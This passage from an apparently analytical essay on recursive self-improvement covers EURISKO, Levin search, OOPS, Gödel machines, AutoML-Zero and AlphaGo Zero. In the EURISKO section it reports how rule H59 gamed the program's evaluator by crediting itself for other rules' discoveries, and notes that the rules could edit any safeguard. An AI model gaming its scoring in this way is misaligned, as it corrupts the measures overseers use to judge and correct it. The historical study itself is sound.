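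By the time Lenat wrote his 1983 paper, this work had taken 1,300 hours of processor time on a Xerox 1100, a personal computer built to run Lisp. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes, so there was time for at most 39,000 battles and perhaps only a few thousand. About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he understood and liked. At that rate, he would have done this about a hundred times. A magazine profile, *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), describes the nightly strategies as a mix of interesting, impractical and ridiculous ones.

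Accounts of the win differ in how much they credit the program. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, EURISKO designed the fleet on principles it had discovered itself, with some help from its inventor. Lenat divided the credit 60/40 in his own favour and said that neither of them could have won alone. By his account, EURISKO produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted much time before EURISKO corrected them. He was therefore part of the evaluator, and the tournament does not show what the loop could have done without him. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, though less extreme, fleet, so another entrant had come quite close to the same idea.

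### Mathematics, chips and simulated evolution

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. It began with AM's concepts from set theory and repeated many of AM's results. In about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, it considered about 1,000 new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, and people later agreed. The 200 included seven useful kinds of slot but only 11 valuable heuristics, about one for every 90 concepts considered. EURISKO rarely tried to create heuristics or slots, but these attempts took up about a quarter of its time in set theory.

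One of the new heuristics was to look for a fast way to do an inverse operation whenever the program was going to need one, even once. It came from comparing multiplication, which was quick, with finding all the ways to factorise a number, which was slow. This is sensible advice for computing in general, but Lenat regretted that EURISKO had found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that mathematicians had left little there for simple generalisation and analogy to find, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

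The work on three-dimensional computer chips was more productive, but it used roughly ten times as much computing time as the fleet designs. EURISKO at first combined materials and electric fields, and it soon rediscovered standard components such as the MOSFET, a common type of transistor. Like AM's early mathematics, these components were short expressions in the language Lenat had chosen. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who advised on the project, thought EURISKO was working at too low a level. The team switched to describing the paths that current takes through a device, and Gibbons agreed to find ways to build any interesting designs.

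After some systematic searching, they returned to heuristics. Rules that favoured symmetry almost immediately led to a small device that computed two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. This device became the basic building block of the team's designs. About one in 500 plausible candidates were interesting, which Lenat thought was a good rate for a program like EURISKO. At one in a billion, the task would have been too hard for the computers of the 1980s, and at one in five, nobody would have needed an AI program. Gibbons had also contributed to the success by moving the search to a level where good ideas were easier to find.

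In another project, simulated animals competed and the fittest produced mutated offspring. EURISKO looked for features that changed together in the animals that did better. For instance, those that became worse at fighting also became more sensitive to nearby predators. A heuristic then made a change to one of these features more likely to come with a change to the other. One animal developed thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation.

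Lenat reported almost no progress when mutation was random and rapid progress when heuristics guided it. This is the most direct comparison of blind and guided search in his paper, though he gave no figures for it. It supports Yudkowsky's view that knowledge can greatly reduce the effort a search takes. But the knowledge was fairly simple, since EURISKO only had to record which changes went together. The search also improved while the simulation and its rules for survival stayed fixed, which is an easier problem than improving the program that carries out the search.

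### When EURISKO changed itself

EURISKO could also work on Lisp programs, including its own. Lenat gave it descriptions of 200 common Lisp functions and about half of the functions he had written for EURISKO. The Lisp function EQ checks whether two expressions are the same object in memory, while EQUAL also accepts separate objects with the same contents. EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, and a heuristic suggested trying the faster EQ test first. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster. This exposed a small fault in that version of Lisp, which its developers immediately fixed.

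EURISKO then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. This occasionally helped, but most replacements introduced bugs. Replacing EQ with EQUAL was usually useless. Lenat compared a large program to a carefully engineered object with thousands of parts in an unstable balance. A random change is more likely to break such an object than to improve it. EURISKO succeeded only when it modified functions that Lenat had already divided into small slots.

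Lenat had also described the main control loop, in which the program chose a task, carried it out and reviewed the result, as a set of units that EURISKO could modify. This let the program explain what it was doing and detect when it might be caught in an endless loop. But its attempts to rewrite the control code never worked, because they always produced bugs. Lenat blamed EURISKO's inadequate mastery of programming and of how learning works. These attempts were the closest EURISKO came to the strict recursion Yudkowsky had in mind.

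A different failure involved the scores. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see what it did so well. After watching it run, he found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so received credit for other rules' work.

This kind of fault was hard to prevent, because the rules could modify all the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually stopped them from modifying a small part of the code, which made EURISKO more reliable. In another incident, the program created a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This rule was among the first it deleted, which limited the damage.

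More insight might have helped EURISKO write better control code, but H59 exploited a separate problem, a weak evaluator that measured a rule's contribution from a list the rule could edit. A cleverer program might have found better ways to exploit the same weakness.

### Where the claim of a stall comes from

Lenat's 1983 paper describes slowdowns in particular fields but no general stall. For example, as EURISKO ran out of things to try in *Traveller*, its list of tasks on that subject shrank, and after some days the program merged it back into the list for games in general. Lenat also warned that the program would eventually get into difficulty if it could not keep adding slots. He revised the paper in October 1982 and ended it by pointing to the program's recent successes and his plans to concentrate on three-dimensional chips.

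In 2008, Yudkowsky gave the clearest statement that EURISKO ran out of steam. He added that Lenat could not push it any further, but he did not describe a particular run or give figures. In a December 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: EURISKO?*, Yudkowsky (1999) mentioned that he did not have the 1983 paper and that Lenat had not answered his email, though he may have read more by 2008.

Lenat's change of direction is better evidence. In 1984, he began building Cyc, a vast collection of everyday knowledge. According to later accounts of his reasons, EURISKO's heuristics for finding heuristics stopped producing new ones after about a dozen uses. Another layer of rules might have multiplied the number of discoveries, but it would eventually have stopped working too.

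EURISKO's author concluded that it had stalled, but there is no published record of how many useful heuristics it found in each successive period, so *k* remains unknown. Nobody has tested whether the decline would have continued on a faster computer. Testing a single new rule could take many simulated experiments, so scarce computing power remains a plausible part of the explanation.

### The source code and the replication question

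Lenat did not release EURISKO's source code, and when people asked for it in later decades, he told them he had kept no copy. He died in August 2023. A few months later, a programmer called White_Flame searched for the names of four files mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found them in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files until Lenat's death. The files included AM, EURISKO and material related to *Traveller*.

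Another programmer, who uses the name seveno4, has since adapted Lenat's code to run on Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat used. The published instructions explain how to start the program but do not report any reproduction of its results. Some people had wondered whether a working program existed, and the code shows that one did, but it does not establish how much of the winning fleets came from EURISKO.

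In the 1980s, Haase partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO from Lenat's descriptions, staying close to the original design, before he turned to his own theory. According to the online discussion *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, almost nobody else had followed up on the program, and Yudkowsky disputed Haase's claim to have improved on it.

*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, proposed a more limited test, which was to try to match EURISKO's victories using machine learning and genetic programming, a method that evolves programs by mutation and selection. The poster suspected that the victories revealed more about the game than about EURISKO. If fleet design mostly decided battles, anyone who could simulate thousands of them would have had a large advantage. One reply added that most entrants probably approached the tournament as role-players, while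 Lenat set out to win by any means the rules allowed.

The discussion lists the full 1981 fleet but includes no working replication, and none appears to have been published since. The explanation is plausible, particularly since nobody connected with EURISKO had played the game before, but it is hard to judge without a comparison. If a simple evolutionary program found an equally strong fleet after a similar number of battles, EURISKO's learned heuristics would look much less important. If it needed vastly more battles, that would suggest the heuristics helped, although Lenat's regular weeding would account for some of the difference.

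### Insight, representation or knowledge

Yudkowsky's explanation fits EURISKO's attempts to change itself. The program replaced AND with OR because a general rule permitted it, but it could not predict how the change would affect H12. A similar inability probably explains the bugs in its control code.

But EURISKO had some ability to abstract. Its near-extreme rule still held after the tournament's rules changed. Lenat also reported that it made fleets symmetrical because symmetry had been useful in chip design, although the program did not understand why. On the weakest reading of the claim, these were small insights. Yudkowsky's diagnosis must then be that EURISKO had too few insights or that they were too shallow, and the published results don't let us measure either.

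Lenat's original explanation, representation, has the best evidence, because operators that had failed for years began to work after he divided up the code. A blog post, *Doug Lenat* (2023), reproduces a passage in which Lenat and Brown said that devising a suitable representation was as serious a problem as building tools for people to work with the program. They were trying to get EURISKO to add slots by itself whenever it entered a new domain.

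A good representation was not enough. EURISKO's control loop was already stored as units, but the program's changes to it still caused bugs. EURISKO also found no powerful new heuristics for mathematics, even after the slots had made useful rewrites common. It largely met Haase's closure condition, since each new heuristic was a unit that other heuristics could modify, but this only made further improvement possible, not easy.

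By the time he began Cyc, Lenat believed that EURISKO knew too little about the world. People seldom run out of ideas completely, he thought, because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of common knowledge. A doctor, for example, might get the idea of surrounding an infection from the way an army surrounds an enemy. Lenat planned for people to enter millions of everyday facts and rules into Cyc by hand. Cyc would then learn by reading and by conducting its own experiments, according to a history of the project quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

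Cyc did not become the independent learner that Lenat had predicted. Liu estimates in *Cyc* that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to accumulate 30 million rules over 40 years, without evidence of general intelligence. It did find practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies and could explain its choices.

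Cyc's history is evidence against the idea that a large enough body of facts will start to improve itself. It is weaker evidence about EURISKO. White_Flame notes that Lenat originally intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant for EURISKO's discovery engine, but there seems to be no published experiment comparing EURISKO with and without Cyc.

A shortage of general knowledge doesn't explain EURISKO's own results very well either. The program had very little common sense in *Traveller*, and Lenat thought this helped. He named *Traveller* and three-dimensional chips as the fields that best met his conditions for automated discovery, because people had barely explored them, the program could test ideas by simulation, and there were far too many possibilities to check by hand. Set theory was just as easy to represent in a computer, but it was already well explored. The supply of easy discoveries and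 the quality of the evaluator may explain the differences between fields better than general knowledge does.

Hanson took Lenat's side in December 2008. He argued that AI researchers had paid too much attention to architecture, the general design of a system, and had wasted effort by starting each project from scratch. He thought machines learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He accepted that people could criticise many of Cyc's choices, but was impressed by how much it contained and how well its parts fitted together. If architecture mattered less than Yudkowsky thought, a better architecture was also less likely to cause a sudden takeoff.

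Hanson also made two predictions that can help test his view. If knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge. And he expected programs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before programs that could use ordinary human writing. Developers of language models instead trained them on huge amounts of ordinary text. The models' success supports Hanson's belief that broad knowledge matters, but goes against his expectation about where machines would get it. That success also depended on an architecture that could learn from text without people first translating it into formal rules.

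EURISKO fits poorly with the view that content matters most. In 1993, Guha and Lenat described content as the bottleneck in AI and dismissed work on architecture, implementation and representation as "empty AIR". Yet a new representation had made EURISKO productive ten years earlier.

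## Searching programs without understanding them

Lenat did not measure how much searching EURISKO's better rules saved. Such savings can be calculated for methods that solve problems by searching through all possible programs. These methods require no understanding of a problem, only a test of whether a program's output solves it, and theorists have worked out how much computation they require. Those results allow Yudkowsky's claim to be stated mathematically, with an insight defined as something that shortens the program a search has to find.

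### Levin search

Anyone who tests programs one at a time soon gets stuck, because some programs never finish. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that avoids this by dividing the available time among all programs, with larger shares for shorter ones. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes how the search sets a time limit *T*, gives each program a probability, and runs each program for at most its probability times *T*. If no program solves the problem, the search doubles *T* and starts again.

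If the programs are strings of random bits, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a program *L* bits long gets a share of 2⁻ᴸ. If it needs *t* steps to produce and check its answer, the search reaches it once *T* is about 2ᴸ × *t*. The earlier rounds only about double the total, because each was half as long as the next. The cost is therefore roughly

2ᴸ × *t*.

Finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps. The search takes twice as long if the program is one bit longer or runs for twice as many steps.

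Levin search is optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that if the best program for some type of problem takes *f*(*k*) steps on a problem of size *k*, Levin search takes at most a constant times *f*(*k*). But the constant is about 2ᴸ, where *L* is the length of that program in bits. For a 500-bit program it is more than 10¹⁵⁰, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. Marcus Hutter later reduced the constant to less than five with a method that searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast. However, the proof search adds a fixed number of steps, which may also be enormous.

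### Insight as a shorter description

Suppose a programming language has eight primitives, the basic instructions that make up its programs. Naming one takes three bits, so a 12-step solution is 36 bits long, and there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, programs of that length. Now add eight well-chosen primitives that each stand for two or three of the old steps. Naming one of 16 primitives takes four bits, but if the solution shrinks to five steps, it is 20 bits long. With the same running time, the search is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times shorter.

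The new primitives make other problems harder. A 12-step solution that uses none of them grows to 48 bits, which makes the search 2¹², or 4,096, times longer. Searches in the two languages take equally long when the new one reduces 12 steps to nine, so an abstraction speeds up the search only on problems whose solutions it shortens enough.

This penalty is severe for anyone who uses the larger language for everything. If it failed to help with just one problem in 1,000, that problem would take long enough to make the average search time about four times what it was before. A simple precaution is to run both searches side by side and give each half the time.

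| 12-step problem | Old language | New language | Time split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| New primitives help | 2³⁶ | 2²⁰ | 2²¹ |
| New primitives don't help | 2³⁶ | 2⁴⁸ | 2³⁷ |

If the search splits its time equally between the old and new languages, the new primitives reduce the average search time if they help with more than about half of the problems. If the new language gets only a tenth of the time, they need to help with only about a tenth of the problems.

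No set of primitives can help with every problem. Schmidhuber points out that most possible pairs of symbol strings share no information, so the solution to one problem usually reveals nothing about another picked at random. Abstractions are useful because the problems people care about tend to be related.

The formula also measures several explanations of EURISKO's stall in the same unit, bits. An insight worth ten bits cuts search time as much as a computer 1,024 times faster would. But a better representation or more knowledge of the subject could save the same ten bits, and the formula does not distinguish among the three. EURISKO's slots, for instance, shortened its code without adding any knowledge of mathematics or games. The formula also assumes a perfect evaluator, so it leaves out faults like the one that let the rule H59 get credit for other rules' work.

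It also doesn't explain where good primitives come from. In the example, there are 576 ways to combine two or three of the old steps. If the system can recognise a useful combination on its own merits, it can find all eight new primitives in 576 tests. If it can only score a complete set of eight, there are nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sets to search. AM could judge ideas one at a time, but only by using rules that Lenat had written.

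### Learning from easier problems

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) applies Levin search to a series of problems and keeps each successful program, so that later programs can run it or edit a copy. For each new problem, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on programs that start from scratch, which limits how much time it can waste on old solutions that don't help.

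He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must transfer the stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 discs. But the procedure that generates the moves is short. It transfers all but the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest, then transfers the others on top of it.

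OOPS started with 71 instructions, and in a week on a personal computer it could not solve the Towers of Hanoi for more than three discs. Schmidhuber then gave it an easier task, writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, and it found a general solution in about 0.3 days. Within a few more days, it found a program that solved the puzzle for every number of discs up to 30. OOPS had used its earlier solution to find a piece of code that changed the probabilities of the instructions after it. This made the search about 1,000 times faster, which is equivalent to about ten bits in Levin's formula.

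This is a clear example of one solution shortening the search for the next. Although OOPS acquired a reusable abstraction, it relied on Schmidhuber's research taste. He chose the easier task because it would teach OOPS about recursion in the programmer's sense, a procedure that calls itself. He also supplied instructions for moving a disc and swapping the roles of the pegs, and assigned higher probabilities to instructions he expected to be useful. OOPS cannot plan its own sequence of easier problems, and a badly chosen sequence can take longer than working on the final problem directly.

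### The Gödel machine

OOPS can change where it searches but not its basic search procedure. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a system that could rewrite all its software, including the part that approves rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine runs two programs at once. One works on the task by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software and whatever its designer knows about the environment. Other axioms define a utility function, which measures how well the machine achieves its goal and takes account of the cost of computation. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

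utility(rewrite now) > utility(keep the present program).

As soon as it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite.

The present program would keep searching for other rewrites, so the value of keeping it already includes anything better it might find later. The proof therefore shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. This result, Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, holds for any utility function the designer can state formally, provided the axioms are consistent. Utility covers the machine's whole future, so the proof also covers the rewrite's effect on later rewrites, and the machine does not need a separate layer of rules for changing its rules.

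Unlike EURISKO, which always introduced bugs when it rewrote its control loop, a Gödel machine would make such a change only after proving it worthwhile. It could also replace its utility function with one that was easier to satisfy only if it proved the replacement better by the original function. But its designer must still choose the right utility function. If that function had added up EURISKO's recorded scores, the machine could have proved a rule like H59 worthwhile.

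The theorem puts no limit on how long the machine takes to find its first proof. A machine that never finds one and so never changes itself is consistent with the theorem. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher uses a form of Levin search to try programs that write proofs, so the factor of 2ᴸ applies here too. If the shortest suitable program is 100 bits long, the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program.

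The machine can improve its proof searcher. Schmidhuber's example is a subroutine that could run twice as fast, and it may be easy to prove that this change is worth making. But even doubling the speed of the whole search saves only as much time as shortening the program being searched for by one bit. To save 50 bits, the machine would need a much better idea of where to look for proofs, and it would have to find that idea with its original search. The Gödel machine is as recursive as a program can be, but the theory gives no reason to expect rapid progress unless its designer supplies useful knowledge at the start.

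Some improvements cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will fail to prove many others. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is an unconvincing description of how people work, because engineers regularly adopt changes that tested well without proving anything about them.

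Schmidhuber left open how to build a practical machine. He asked which theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the machine would not have to prove them from scratch, which amounts to asking which insights to give it. Apparently, no one has published a case of a full Gödel machine improving itself on a practical task. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the self-improving systems people use rely on statistical estimates or benchmark results instead of proofs. One of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but does not require proofs.

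### Human knowledge in the search space

Practical program searches avoid Levin's enormous constants partly because people choose search spaces where good candidates are common. In neural architecture search, for example, a program arranges the layers of a neural network, but experts have already designed those layers. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites three comparisons from 2019, including one by Li and Talwalkar, which found that advanced search methods were often only slightly better than picking candidates at random from the same space.

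If one candidate in 20 is good, 60 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one, so a cleverer method can save little time. Random search probably does well in these comparisons because the designers had already put their insight into the building blocks, not because a search needs no insight.

Real and colleagues at Google removed much of that help. Their system, AutoML-Zero, built complete learning algorithms from up to 65 mathematical operations typically learned by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. Even for a trivial task, good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10¹² in this space. One processor core testing 10,000 candidates a second would need about three years, on average, to find one at random.

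They used evolution instead. Each population started as 100 to 1,000 empty programs. In each cycle, the system picked ten programs at random, copied the best of them, usually with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population. The change could add or remove an instruction, alter part of one, or replace a whole section of the program. Typically, 100 to 1,000 of these populations ran in parallel for five days and occasionally exchanged programs. At the speeds reported in the paper, this amounts to between 90 billion and 4 trillion candidate programs.

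Starting from empty programs, evolution produced two-layer neural networks and the standard method for training them, gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. Real and colleagues then changed the task to distinguishing pairs of categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. The best evolved algorithm outperformed a hand-designed network trained by gradient descent, and it used several techniques that researchers also use, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training. Other experiments started from an existing algorithm. When training data was scarce, evolution added random noise similar to dropout, a common method for preventing a network from memorising its examples.

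People had still supplied a lot of structure. Each candidate had separate parts for setting up its memory, making predictions and learning from the correct answers. The system ran these parts in the usual order for machine learning and provided operations on vectors and matrices, which suit neural networks. For the first experiments, the researchers labelled the data with randomly generated neural networks, so they knew a neural network could solve the task. They also checked for programs that behaved identically, which saved three-quarters of the evaluation time, and gave the system a reliable way to score candidates.

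The results are strong evidence that general ideas can come without human-like thought. Weight averaging and gradient descent work on a wide range of problems, and the best algorithm kept its advantage on other image datasets. The system found these ideas through blind changes because it could build on partial successes and test vastly more candidates than EURISKO could.

But AutoML-Zero's discoveries did not improve its search. The evolved algorithms learned to classify images, while the rules for mutation and selection stayed the same. Real and colleagues list Lenat's work among the early searches for self-improving programs and explain that they did not require their own programs to improve themselves. Their experiments show that blind search can discover useful abstractions, but they don't show that it can sustain recursive improvement.

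### Measuring what is worth pursuing

People also chose the tasks for AutoML-Zero and OOPS. A system working alone would have to decide which problems to use its computing time on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, lists research taste among the abilities that current systems lack. It cites *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) as a first formal treatment of research taste.

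In this theory, data is interesting if more work on it is likely to produce a shorter description. A million digits of pi look random at first, but a short program can generate them. Television static also looks random, but no amount of work will compress it, so it is not interesting. As a system spends more computing time on the data, the shortest program it can find shrinks in sudden drops, and each drop is a discovery. Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure new data together with what the system already knows, so a new fact can be interesting because it simplifies old knowledge.

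They ask whether past drops can predict future ones. The answer depends on what kinds of data the system is likely to meet. If shorter strings are more probable, then the chance of another drop is roughly

2⁻ˢ,

where *s* is the length of the stall since the last one. They measure *s* by how much more complex a model of the data the system has considered, in bits, not by the clock. A stall that is ten bits longer makes another discovery about 1,000 times less likely. The number and size of earlier discoveries hardly matter.

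The chance of progress starts higher if strings that short programs can generate are more probable, but it still falls exponentially during a stall. If the best description so far is 101 bits longer than the most complex model the system has considered, the chance of another drop in length is about 100 times greater than under the first assumption, and the expected saving is about 2,500 times greater. If the data also tends to come from fast programs, the system is likely to make almost no further progress, because it would probably have found any better description already.

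To check these results, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems. They tested about 120 million programs in one, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third, running each program for up to 100,000 steps. In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, and expected gains shrank the longer a stall lasted. Under the assumption that favours fast programs, the outlook was less pessimistic than in the theory.

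These tests are very different from scientific research. The proofs involve running times that grow faster than any computer could calculate, so most of those running times are physically impossible. The experiments avoid this problem but use tiny programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect some natural subjects, such as biology and climate, to behave differently. In these fields, a long history of discoveries may predict further progress better than the date of the latest discovery does.

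The results also raise doubts about Lenat's decision to keep EURISKO on one field through a lull. Under the first two assumptions, a long lull is a good reason to switch fields. Lenat's approach makes more sense if later discoveries in a field depend on a long history of earlier ones, the case the theory does not yet cover.

Chen and colleagues write that research taste is "beginning to acquire a theory". So far, the theory mainly covers when to give up on a problem. It requires a record of progress on that problem, so it gives no basis for choosing between two problems that nobody has tried. A researcher might prefer one because it resembles something that worked before. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that such knowledge helps and treat it as a better starting assumption about the data, but they do not show how a system would acquire it.

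A more practical approach is to ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked, but doubt that it will extend to fields people have not explored. They also point out that a machine may learn very little from a problem that teaches a person a lot, because the two know different things and learn in different ways.

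## Learning by self-play in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, had feedback that AutoML-Zero lacked. Each improvement to its neural network strengthened the search that trained the network. The program started from the rules of Go and random weights, used no human games, and within days played better than any person. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The two programs are the strongest historical evidence against the idea that a closed loop soon runs out of improvements.

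In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Programs that relied on handwritten rules reached only strong amateur level. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned from records of human games before playing against themselves. One of them, now called AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

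### How the loop works

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge the resulting positions.
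2. **Play.** The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than *p* does. The program picks its move from these and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, *z*.
3. **Train.** The program adjusts the network's weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
4. **Repeat.** The next games use the better network, so the search starts from better suggestions.

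At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √(total visits) / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, *P* is the probability the network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves the network gives a high probability, but turns to others if those lead to bad positions.

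Training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*′‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the winner, the second measures disagreement with the search, and the third discourages large weights (θ).

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 5%. The search tries A first, finds strong replies to it, and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. B's new probability is 75%, so training raises the probability the network gives B. In a similar position, the search will reach B sooner and have more simulations left to explore the moves that follow.

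The loop turns search results into general knowledge because the network uses the same weights for every position. Each search result applies to one position, but using it to correct the network also changes the network's judgement of similar positions that it has never searched. This judgement can greatly narrow the search. With 300 possible moves per turn, there are 8.1 billion ways to play the next four moves, but a network that can reliably pick out five good candidates each time leaves only 625. On the weakest reading of Yudkowsky's claim, such a network has insight.

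### Training and match results

AlphaGo Zero first trained for about three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72. A second version, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had handcrafted features, so this is one of several cases in which a general method outperformed one with built-in human knowledge.

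In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final results for AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. After nine hours of training in chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. After 12 hours in shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo. After 13 days in Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong.

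These short training times required a great deal of hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate its games. If AlphaGo Zero's games averaged 200 moves, its three-day run involved 1.6 trillion simulations and about 12 years of thinking time, spread over many machines. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, David Silver, who led the research, said AlphaGo Zero showed that algorithms mattered much more than data or computing power. That is fair if AlphaGo Zero is compared with AlphaGo Lee, which took months to train and needed 12 times as many chips to play. But AlphaGo Zero's algorithm would have been little use on the computer that ran EURISKO.

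### Strength with and without search

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero after its 40-day training run, both with its usual search and with the network playing its first choice of move without search.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
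| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network came close to that level without looking ahead at all, so it had absorbed much of what earlier searches had found. Search still added more than 2,100 Elo points, so the network alone was far from a complete substitute for looking ahead.

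AlphaZero also searched far more selectively than Stockfish in chess. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won their match when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so examined about 10,000 times fewer positions. That ratio overstates the saving in computation, because AlphaZero's network uses much more computation than Stockfish to evaluate each position.

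Yudkowsky's test for recursion was to put the old tool back and see how much progress slows. Another experiment comes close to this. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on a fixed collection of human games. It played better at first and was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. The self-play games got better as the network did, which probably explains much of the difference. A cleaner test would have stopped updating the program that generated the self-play games and continued training on its output.

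### Why progress slowed

The learning curve flattened as the programs became stronger. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to go from random moves to AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 points. A 40-day run lasted about 27 times as long and ended less than 1,500 points higher. The comparison is rough because the longer run used a larger network.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. It scored 57% in their final match, counting draws as half a point, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. In shogi, it overtook Elmo after 110,000 steps and finished with a lead of roughly 400 points. Part of this difference comes from the many draws in top-level chess, which keep ratings close together.

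The slowdown has several possible causes. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so there may be little left to gain against a strong opponent. A network of fixed size can store only a limited amount. DeepMind also cut the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, by 90% three times during AlphaZero's training. The published results don't show how much each of these contributed, if at all.

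The loop clearly meets one of Sunehag's conditions for recursive gain, because each network helped to produce the next. It does not continue to meet the other, that a comparable improvement must take less work than before. A better network did not reduce the work of playing the next game, although it did make that game more informative. This may have been enough to speed up learning early in training, but later each equal gain in strength took more games.

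### Human concepts and new ones

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether a simple formula could predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity on many positions. Many concepts were predictable, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many of these became predictable at around the same point in training, when the program's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly. This method shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

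AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go knowledge. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. It later found standard sequences for playing in the corners, then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. But it learned some things in an unusual order. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

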